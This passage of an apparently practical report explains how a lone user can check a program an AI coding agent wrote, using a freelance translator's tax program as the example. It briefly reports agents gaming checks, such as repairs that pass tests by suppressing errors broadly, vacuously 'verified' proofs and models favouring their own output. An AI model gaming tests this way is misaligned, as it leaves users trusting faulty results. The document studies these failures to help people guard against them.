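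The agent can list only the assumptions it recognised as choices. If it took for granted that the tax year starts in January, it may not list that. The translator can uncover some of these missing assumptions by asking about a specific case, such as "What happens if a client pays twice by mistake and I send the money back in the next tax year?" To answer, the agent has to follow that case through the program. The translator can then put the same case in a small file and see whether the program does what the agent said.

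## Using a second agent, a second build or a proof

Most of the checks so far depend on the translator's attention, which is limited. If the program had ten thousand users, it would run for many more hours on more varied data, and a few of those users would be experts. Machines can now cheaply make up for some of what is missing. A second agent can review the code, another can build the program again for comparison, and a proof checker can confirm that the code meets a written specification. All three belong to full checking, so the translator needs them only if the program starts moving money or its totals go into a tax return.

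### What a second agent finds

The translator opens a new session with a different agent and gives it the written requirement, the code and a copy of some bank exports. The agent looks for faults and, for each one, gives an example of a transaction that the program gets wrong. This second agent should run on a different company's model from the first, because the models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better human work.

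Reviewers are very accurate when they know exactly what the program should do. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models 1,036 short programs, each with a written requirement. When the models only had to accept or reject a program, they accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%. Asking for fixes was useful despite the extra false alarms, because 93% of the fixes for faulty programs passed the tests.

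Both false-alarm rates depend on which programs count as correct. They rise to 10.6% and 16.0% if every program that passed the audit's tests counts. But Farrag later found real defects in 79 of those 424 programs, so many of the apparent false alarms were justified. Under the original scoring, the older models in the study that Farrag repeated rejected 61% of the supposedly correct programs when they had to explain and fix, compared with 20% for Farrag's models.

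If the rates of 0.8% and 5.9% applied to the translator's program, a reviewer's approval would cut the chance of a fault from 56% to about 1%. They may not apply, because Farrag's reviewers had a requirement to compare each program with, while most of the faults expected in the translator's program involve rules the translator never stated. For example, a program that counts savings transfers as income may be consistent with a request that never mentions savings.

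Reviewers miss more in larger programs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had later found and fixed. They did not tell the AI reviewers that there was a bug. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Its reviews cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified the bug 47.7% of the time.

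Half of these bugs were found only when somebody reported a problem after the change had become part of the software. That half is the closest available measure of what the translator's missing users would have found. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of those bugs, which is a lot for about three dollars.

But the translator should expect less, because reviewers struggled with bugs that required outside knowledge. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. The savings fault is even harder to find, because the code may contain no clue about which account holds the savings.

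Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) assessed both how many defects reviewers found and how useful their comments were, using somewhat older models and 174 changes with one known defect each. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. Sensible comments are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has found the defect that matters.

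Some objections are wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists common kinds, including requirements the reviewer invented, excessive worry about extreme cases, and complaints about speed when nobody asked for a fast program. The translator's reviewer might reject the program because it doesn't prepare VAT returns, an objection that could be a useful reminder or irrelevant.

A false alarm does more damage if the reviewer acts on it. Farrag ran the fixes that reviewers proposed for programs with no known defect, and 28.9% failed the tests or did not run. The translator should therefore let the reviewer report faults but not edit the program.

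Every reported fault also needs an example of the program itself failing. Farrag tried OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, as a reviewer that could execute code. It caught all 157 faulty programs in the sample but rejected 26 of the 143 that counted as correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it ran only its own corrected version without checking whether the original failed. The translator can put the reported transaction in a small file, run the existing program on it and see whether the fault occurs.

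When there are many bug reports, other agents can do the first round of sorting. Luu found that independent agents greatly reduced false alarms by checking an alleged bug repeatedly, and also by reviewing it from different points of view. A developer told Luu about spending a day on poor reports that Anthropic had forwarded from its Mythos model. Luu, who was then using what seemed to be a slightly weaker model and had no known false alarms, concluded that the checking process mattered at least as much as the model.

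*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers entirely, partly because the best agents went from fixing about 2% of a set of real software problems to more than 70% by late 2025. This is indirect evidence, because fixing a problem someone has described is easier than noticing an unreported one. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that people and agents catch different bugs, since the best agent found 71.9% alone and 82.1% when combined with the original human reviews. The comparison hardly matters for the translator, because nobody else was going to read the code.

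### Building the program twice

The translator could also ask another agent to build the program again from the same request, then run both versions on two years of bank exports. The translator can compare the two programs' answers without knowing the right ones in advance. The comparison is most useful if the two programs make different mistakes.

Engineers have long used a similar method, called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs were run on a million more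 tests.

Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. The paper's statistics imply that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities.

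Programs written by agents also tend to fail on the same tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

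The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, but a much smaller one can contain them. An ambiguous passage about angles caused further failures. Unlike in the Shape of Code analysis, the researchers traced these shared mistakes in the code.

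Changing the agent or the programming language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, where different agent systems had written the two programs. In 87 of the pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this improvement probably came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures.

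*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains on 224 programming-contest problems. It used twelve models, many of them small or old by late 2026. Among programs that passed basic tests, 88% of single programs were fully correct, compared with 91% of five-program votes, which is less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely helped, so the translator should use another company's model instead of giving the first one a different prompt.

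Shared errors make comparing two programs less useful, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong in 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of cases.

Two wrong programs may still give different answers, which would reveal an error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers more often.

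This 60% is the chance that two wrong answers match. It happens to equal the chance that the second program is wrong when the first is, but the two figures measure different things. Wrong answers may match less often in software, where a wrong total can take many values. The table uses 60% for matching answers in both columns only as an illustration.

| Outcome when each program is wrong in 20% of cases | Independent errors | Second program wrong in 60% of the first's failures |
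|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Chance of an error when the programs agree | 3.6% | 9.1% |

Even when the programs' errors are strongly related, an answer they agree on has about a 9% chance of being wrong, down from 20%. The translator also has to investigate the 21% of cases where the programs disagree.

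This calculation is of little use when the request is ambiguous. If neither agent knows which account holds the savings, both may reasonably count the €2,000 as income, and further builds will probably repeat the mistake. But sometimes agents guess differently. One program might count a dollar payment at the bank's exchange rate while the other skips it, which would show the translator that the request needs a rule for foreign payments. Taking the majority result from three programs would hide this disagreement, so a lone user should look at where the programs differ.

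For the translator, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. Give the second agent the original request and any written examples, but not the first program or its explanation, which would pass on the first agent's assumptions.
2. Run both programs on the same exports and compare how they treat each transaction. Totals can match even when individual entries are wrong.
3. Group the disagreements by payer or payee, because one missing rule may explain a dozen of them.
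4. Settle each group using an invoice, a bank statement or official tax guidance.
5. Add the missing rules to the written requirement, have the first program corrected and run the comparison again.

The second build costs little, and the translator can delete it afterwards. Most of the work is in settling the disagreements.

### What a proof guarantees

A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. An agent writes a specification in a formal language such as Dafny or Lean, then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, which is ordinary software rather than an AI model, confirms each step. The translator doesn't have to trust the agent's reasoning, but still has to decide whether the specification describes the program they want.

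Agents have become good at proving small programs correct. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three agents on 161 small problems. When these problems were first used to evaluate AI systems, the best systems completed only one from start to finish. In the 2026 test, the best agent wrote the program and proved it correct up to 96.2% of the time on problems without errors in the supplied materials. The system in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) produced successful proofs for 92.7% of the 782 programs in another collection.

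Bigger programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 programs with several connected parts from real software and specified 2,705 properties for agents to prove. The best agent proved every property for 27 of the programs, and no agent tested could do the same for ten others. The translator's tax program would probably be closer to the small problems, so an agent may well be able to prove it correct.

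A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. One example from Ye and colleagues concerns a bank's ledger. In plain words, it requires that for every account *a* and ledger *L*,

if *a* is not already in *L*, then after the program adds *a* to *L*, the balance of *a* is 0.

This property seems a sensible description of opening an account, but it concerns only the new account. A program that erased everyone else's account whenever it opened a new one would also meet it. Somebody has to think of another property to rule that out.

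Some programs pass a proof checker even though nothing has been proved about their results. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method for generating checked programs. On one set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no general statement of what the result should be. The checker had mostly confirmed more basic properties, such as that the program would eventually finish. The method's sample prompt didn't ask for such a statement, so the problem was more in calling the programs "verified" than in the programs themselves.

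Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each program to meet a written specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. The researchers illustrate how this can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that always returns 0 meets it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

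Experts get specifications wrong too. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications that people had written as reference answers, and the people responsible for the problem set accepted every finding. In 13 other cases, the English description had another reasonable meaning. Over several attempts, the best agent wrote specifications judged valid for up to 98.8% of the problems, though the agents themselves made those judgements, with some inspection by the researchers. Agents may now be better than people at translating a clear sentence into formal language, but they can't determine which meaning the user intended if the sentence has two.

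In the translator's case, an agent might specify that income is the sum of all positive amounts in the export. The program with the savings fault meets that specification for every possible export, and a proof would confirm this. A better specification would count only payments from accounts on a list of clients, but the translator has to supply the list.

The translator can test a specification without reading formal language. Vempaty and colleagues describe running a specification on sample answers to see whether it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. The eight tests for the translator's program already provide right answers. In the savings-transfer test, a good specification would accept an income of €3,000 and reject €5,000. A specification that accepts both is too weak to rule out the savings fault.

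Proofs are most useful for properties that almost anyone would want. A photo-renaming script should never give two files the same name or change their contents, and the tax program should put every transaction under exactly one heading. Even then, a proof relies on assumptions about things outside the program, such as how the computer stores files or what the columns in the bank's export mean. For most one-off programs, a preview and a working backup provide much of the same protection with less effort.

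### Faults that a machine can recognise

The strongest case for using agents to do the testing that missing users would have done is that agents have found faults in software that already has many users. Luu reports that two developers tried agent-directed random testing on their own code. With fairly little effort, they also found bugs in the three main web browsers and in the HTML specification, which defines how web pages should work. Some of the bugs Luu found with agents were security problems. These are developers' own accounts, so they don't show how many faults the agents missed.

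Still, if agents can find faults that remained in browsers despite heavy use, it seems reasonable to hope that a program with one user could be better checked for crashes, corrupted files and weak password checks than a commercial product was a few years ago.

Agents can recognise many of these faults without knowing anything about the user, because a program that crashes or lets a stranger read bank data is wrong for almost everyone. If an agent attempts an attack and it succeeds, the agent knows it has found a problem. But a €2,000 payment from an account with "savings" in its name might be a transfer for the translator and income for someone whose client has that name, and an agent can't learn which it is by running the program.

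In the earlier estimate for the translator's program, 15 of the 40 rules depended on facts the translator hadn't stated. If a second agent found every fault in the other 25, the chance that the program still contained a fault would fall only from 56% to 54%. If the translator had already stated the facts behind 12 of those 15 rules, the same review would cut the chance from about 20% to 14%.

The translator can also ask the reviewer which rules it cannot confirm from the request and the data. If the answers exposed half of the wrong guesses, and the reviewer found nothing else, the chance of a fault would fall from 56% to 35%. That is a much bigger improvement than finding every fault in the other 25 rules, and the reviewer only has to identify the rules it cannot confirm.

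## Trial use, later changes and handing the program on

Once the translator's program passes all its tests, the translator can spend a few months working out the tax with both the program and their usual notebook before relying on the program. This is a parallel run, in which the user does the same work with the new program and the old method and compares the results.

A parallel run covers things that tests on old bank exports can't. The translator wrote the rules while looking through two years of past transactions, so the program probably handles those well. New months bring payments that nobody anticipated. New months also test the translator's own part of the job, such as downloading the right file for the right dates.

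### Three months with the program and the notebook

The run has to last long enough for ordinary events to come up. An event that happens once a month on average has a 95% chance of occurring within three months, and one that happens four times a year has a 63% chance. A yearly event has only a 22% chance, so made-up exports cover those better. Three months is a sensible length for a program that runs monthly, while two or three weeks might be enough for one used every day. These lengths come from arithmetic and judgement, not studies of parallel runs.

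The translator should compare individual transactions as well as totals, because three matching totals are very little evidence. If all of the roughly 50 transactions from the three months match, the program probably misfiles fewer than 6% of transactions like these. The translator should also complete the notebook before opening the program, because someone who has already seen the program's figure may stop looking for mistakes once the notebook matches it.

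Suppose the run lasts from April to June, with these results:

| Month | Income, notebook | Income, program | Expenses, both | Set-aside, notebook | Set-aside, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | €3,100 | €3,100 | €150 | €885 | €885 |
| May | €3,600 | €3,200 | €200 | €1,020 | €900 |
| June | €2,900 | €3,300 | €100 | €840 | €960 |
| Total | €9,600 | €9,600 | €450 | €2,745 | €2,745 |

In May, the notebook has two €400 payments from the same agency and the program has only one. The translator suspects the program has dropped a real payment as a duplicate, and sets aside the larger amount, €1,020, until the question is settled. But the bank statement shows the second payment arrived on 2 June. The translator had entered it in the notebook on 29 May, when the agency emailed that the money was on its way. Since the translator owes tax on payments when they arrive, the program was right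 in both months.

Comparing the three-month totals would not have revealed this, because both are €9,600. In December, the same habit would have put €400 in the wrong tax year. If the translator had told the agent only that May's income was €400 too low, the agent might have changed a correct rule to match a mistake in the notebook.

An old method can be wrong even after long use. In a 1998 study listed by Panko, Lukasic rebuilt two working spreadsheets in a financial modelling language and found errors in 2.2% of the cells in one and 2.5% in the other. The translator should therefore use outside records to settle each disagreement between the old method and the new program, as with two separately built programs.

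Software teams sometimes deliberately keep old mistakes when they rewrite a program. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) describes a project in which agents replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program. The team ran the same tests on both versions and treated the old code, including its bugs, as the specification. Keeping the bugs can make sense when other software depends on the old behaviour, but nothing depends on the mistakes in the translator's notebook. The team also had to throw away the first set of tests an agent generated, because it checked nothing.

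If the program turns out to be wrong, the translator can have it corrected and rerun the earlier months. This takes minutes, because the notebook figures already exist. Another new month is then worth adding to the trial.

The two methods can agree completely and still be wrong, because the translator supplied the rules for both. If the translator wrongly believes that they can't deduct the cost of a desk, both methods will leave it out. An hour with an accountant is more likely to reveal such an error than another three months of comparison.

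### When there is no old method

Someone who has just started freelancing has no notebook to compare with, but they can work out the first two or three months by hand. This is tedious, but it also shows them whether they understand their own rules.

A physical count can sometimes take the place of an old method. If a box held 60 tablets and the medication log shows 23 doses of one tablet each, 37 should remain. If 38 remain, the log may contain a dose that nobody took. The count doesn't show whether the program gives the right time for the next dose, so the user has to check that against the prescription.

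If a program takes actions, the user can have it only suggest them at first. For the first month, a script that files incoming invoices could list where it would put each one while the user continues to file them by hand.

### Checks to keep after the trial

Once the translator stops keeping the notebook, there is no second figure to compare with the program's each month. Thorne and Collins recommend basic checks before anyone uses a spreadsheet's results, including whether all the expected records are there, whether dates and units make sense, and whether the subtotals add up. The translator can have the program run several of these checks automatically and show the results above the set-aside amount.

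| Monthly check | Example of a normal result | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance equals last month's closing balance | €4,210.55 in both | The exports overlap or leave out some days |
| Rows read and rows skipped add up to the rows in the file | 18 + 0 = 18 | The program lost some rows |
| All headings together match the change in the balance | Difference of €0.00 | The program misread or double-counted an amount |
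| Column names and date format match the saved ones | All match | The bank has changed its export |
| Names that have not appeared before | Two, both listed | A rule may be missing |

If any of the first four checks fails, the program should stop and show no set-aside amount, because a small warning beside a normal-looking figure is easy to ignore. The program should also give a reason for every skipped row, even if the counts add up.

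A careless repair can disable these checks. Suppose the bank renames a column, the program stops, and the translator asks the agent to get rid of the error message. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a study of agents that maintain software, describes repairs that passed the tests by suppressing a problem broadly instead of fixing it precisely. A similar repair to the tax program would ignore every row that causes an error. The translator should ask the agent to support the new format and keep the check, then load a file with a missing column to confirm that the program still stops.

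None of the first four checks can detect a payment under the wrong heading, so the translator still needs to work out a few cases by hand. Ten randomly chosen rows have a 65% chance of including a mistake if the program misfiles one row in ten, but only 10% if it misfiles one in a hundred. The translator can check more efficiently by looking at every new name and every unusually large amount, plus a few random rows each quarter.

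Once a year, the translator should also work through a whole month by hand and reread the rules. A program can become wrong without anyone changing it, for example if the government changes a tax rate.

### What happens when an agent changes a working program

In July, the translator asks for a chart of how much work they did each month. The agent finds invoice dates in the payment references and makes the program sort payments by those dates. The chart is correct, but the program now also uses the invoice date to decide which tax year a payment belongs to. July's set-aside amount looks normal because every payment that month happened to be for a July invoice.

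The seventh of the eight saved tests catches the mistake immediately. In that test, a client pays €900 in January for a December invoice, and the program should report €3,000 of income for the old year. It now reports €3,900, which raises the set-aside amount from €870 to €1,140. Without the saved test, the translator might not have noticed the mistake until the next tax return.

Agents often break things in this way. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten AI models on 280 sequences of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 real software projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

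The models completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the sequences ended with every test passing. The drop is mostly due to the compounding described earlier, since 0.95^20 is 36%. The models got through all 20 requests without a mistake in 39% of attempts, which is close to that figure, and in some of the others they had repaired their mistakes by the end. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later change broke something that had worked. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was damage to behaviour unrelated to the request, as with the translator's chart.

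The models' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When the models reviewed finished code, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers did far better on the short programs described in the previous section. One likely reason is that the faulty code here came from agents that had already tested it and declared it finished.

Older tests on longer jobs gave worse results. In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents worked through up to 20 rounds of changes on each of 100 tasks. Most of the 20 models broke something in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two broke something in fewer than half.

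*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the translator's situation, because agents wrote their own programs from scratch and then extended them step by step. None of the 15 models completed any of the 36 problems with every test passing at every step. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of steps. It passed the tests of the main functions at 66.8% of steps, so a person who tried one of its programs briefly would often have seen it work.

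The translator's program is probably smaller than most of these, and newer models may break fewer things. In real use, the translator can also tell the agent when something is wrong. So the exact rates don't apply here, but a rate of four in ten, or even one in ten, would be too high to accept a change without running the saved tests.

When the translator runs them also matters. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents the same task twice, starting once from human developers' code and once from the agents' own earlier changes. The agents completed the task with all earlier tests still passing 33.6% of the time from the developers' code and 19.6% of the time from their own. When their own code passed all the earlier tests at the start, they succeeded 56.6% of the time, about as often as from the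 developers' code (54.3%). When it already failed some, they ended with everything passing only 1.9% of the time.

The 1.9% figure is so low partly because the agents had to repair old failures that nobody had mentioned. They were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task itself. The translator should therefore fix a failed test before asking for anything else.

For each change, the translator could follow these steps:

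1. Save a copy of the working program.
2. Ask for one change and add a test for it.
3. Run all the saved tests, with the expected answers in a file that the agent can't edit.
4. Run the old and new versions on last year's exports and list every transaction that they treat differently. For a new chart, the list should be empty.
5. If a test fails, tell the agent which one and what the right answer is, then run all the tests again. If several repairs fail, go back to the saved copy.

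Telling the agent exactly which tests failed saves time. Cuadron and Gupta found that, for two models, naming the failed tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. All the tests need to run again after a repair because it can break something else. Adding a round of repairs after each failed request raised the share of sequences of requests in which something broke by 3 to 9 percentage points. False alarms did little harm, since correct work still passed its tests after about 98% of unnecessary repairs.

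### Rebuilding from the same request

If the translator loses the program, or its code becomes a mess, they may want to give the original request to an agent again. This will produce a different program, and the translator can't infer much about it from their months of using the old one.

In *AfterVibe* (2026), an agent carried out each of 72 programming tasks three times from the same starting code and written specification. Versions that passed the researchers' checks worked alike, although their code differed somewhat. But both versions passed in only 83 of the 200 pairs compared, and in some of the other pairs only one did. Small differences in the request can also affect the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning typically moved accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

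A good written record makes rebuilding safer, but it can be longer than the program. *Disposable Implementations* describes an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein in which Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a 239-line part of a forecasting library three times. The model worked from 805 lines of records covering the purpose, past decisions and tests. The translator's equivalents are the list of rules, the saved tests and the notes from the parallel run. A rebuilt program should pass the tests, match the old version's output on past exports and then go through a new trial.

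### Faults that stay hidden for years

Some faults cause no trouble until circumstances change. Thorne and Collins describe an error in a spreadsheet used to design the ventilation of a children's hospital in Edinburgh. It went unnoticed for eight years, until officials judged the finished building unsafe to open. The repairs cost £16 million. In South Africa, an actuary's spreadsheet system reportedly overpaid departing members of a pension fund for several years because someone had typed a fixed value into it.

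The translator's program could contain a similar fault. Suppose it assumes that the translator earns too little to have to charge VAT. That is true for years and every test passes, but in a good year the translator goes over the limit and the program still leaves out VAT. To guard against this, the translator can have the program check its assumptions, for example by showing a warning when yearly income reaches 80% of the limit.

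A workaround can also hide a fault until the person who knows about it leaves. The Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race over 2,400 metres, was about 37 metres too short in 2026 because of an error in a spreadsheet of starting positions. Experienced staff had known that the spreadsheet needed a correction but had never built it in, and their successors didn't know about it. If the translator always deletes one odd row from the bank export before loading it, the program will seem to work until somebody else loads the file.

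### How private programs acquire other users

This report has so far assumed that nobody else will use the program, but surveys of spreadsheets at work suggest that this is often wrong. *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2008) reports survey answers from 1,597 people, most of them in business. Only 13.5% said that the spreadsheets they created had no other users, while 49.9% said that two to five other people used them. Even among the least experienced users, whose spreadsheets were smaller and less important, only 23.4% were the sole user.

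Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen interviewed 27 employees of Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, for *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams* (2010). On average, the employees' spreadsheets lasted more than five years and had 13 users, though a few old, widely shared files could account for much of both averages. Other workplaces differ. In a university survey reported in *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019), 62% of 37 staff said their spreadsheets typically had two to five users, and only 16% said major ones lasted more than two years.

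A translator who works alone has fewer people to share with than an office worker does, so a larger share of translators' personal programs probably stays private. But a friend who also freelances may ask for a copy. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) describes a company workbook that had been in use for three months and had only one user, its author. The company already planned to have other employees maintain parts of it and had set no limit on how long it would be used.

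The friend may have a different bank, clients who pay in dollars and other tax rules, so the translator's years of good results may not apply. An error would now harm somebody else too, so the program needs more checking. Keeping the program private is a reasonable choice. Saffron kept the rebuilt screen-sharing window private to avoid making others review machine-generated code in a language Saffron didn't know well.

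### What to write down before sharing

In the interviews by Hermans and colleagues, 85% of employees said they often passed spreadsheets to colleagues, and 70% had struggled to understand one they received. Their most common problems were working out how the sheets were related and which cells the formulas used. They also needed to know where to enter data and where to find the results.

An agent can explain how the parts of a program fit together, but it can't know what the translator has never written down. Before a second person relies on the program, the translator should record:

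- what the program is for, which country and tax year it covers, and what it doesn't handle
- which file it needs, where to get it and which results are safe to use
- every rule, its source, and which rules depend on the translator's own accounts or clients
- anything the translator does by hand before or after running it
- the saved tests, their correct answers and the date the current version last passed them
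- known faults, who may change the program, and whom to tell about a wrong result

Without an agreement about changes, several versions of the program can soon be in circulation. In the organisation surveyed in *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2022), 92% of respondents said that shared spreadsheets had no protection, and 52% said that any user could modify them. The translator should keep one main copy and a list of everyone who has the program, so that corrections also reach the friend.

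The friend should then do their own parallel run, using their own bank exports and working out the first few months by hand. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes how a non-developer, who did about 80% of the work, and a developer tested and repaired a Romanian-language app four times before giving it to colleagues. By their own judgement the app was then nearly free of bugs, but the colleagues' data could still reveal faults that theirs had not.

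If the friend tells the translator that the program skips dollar payments, this will be the first fault report from another user. The translator should add a skipped payment to the saved tests, have the fault corrected, and check whether it affected their own past results.
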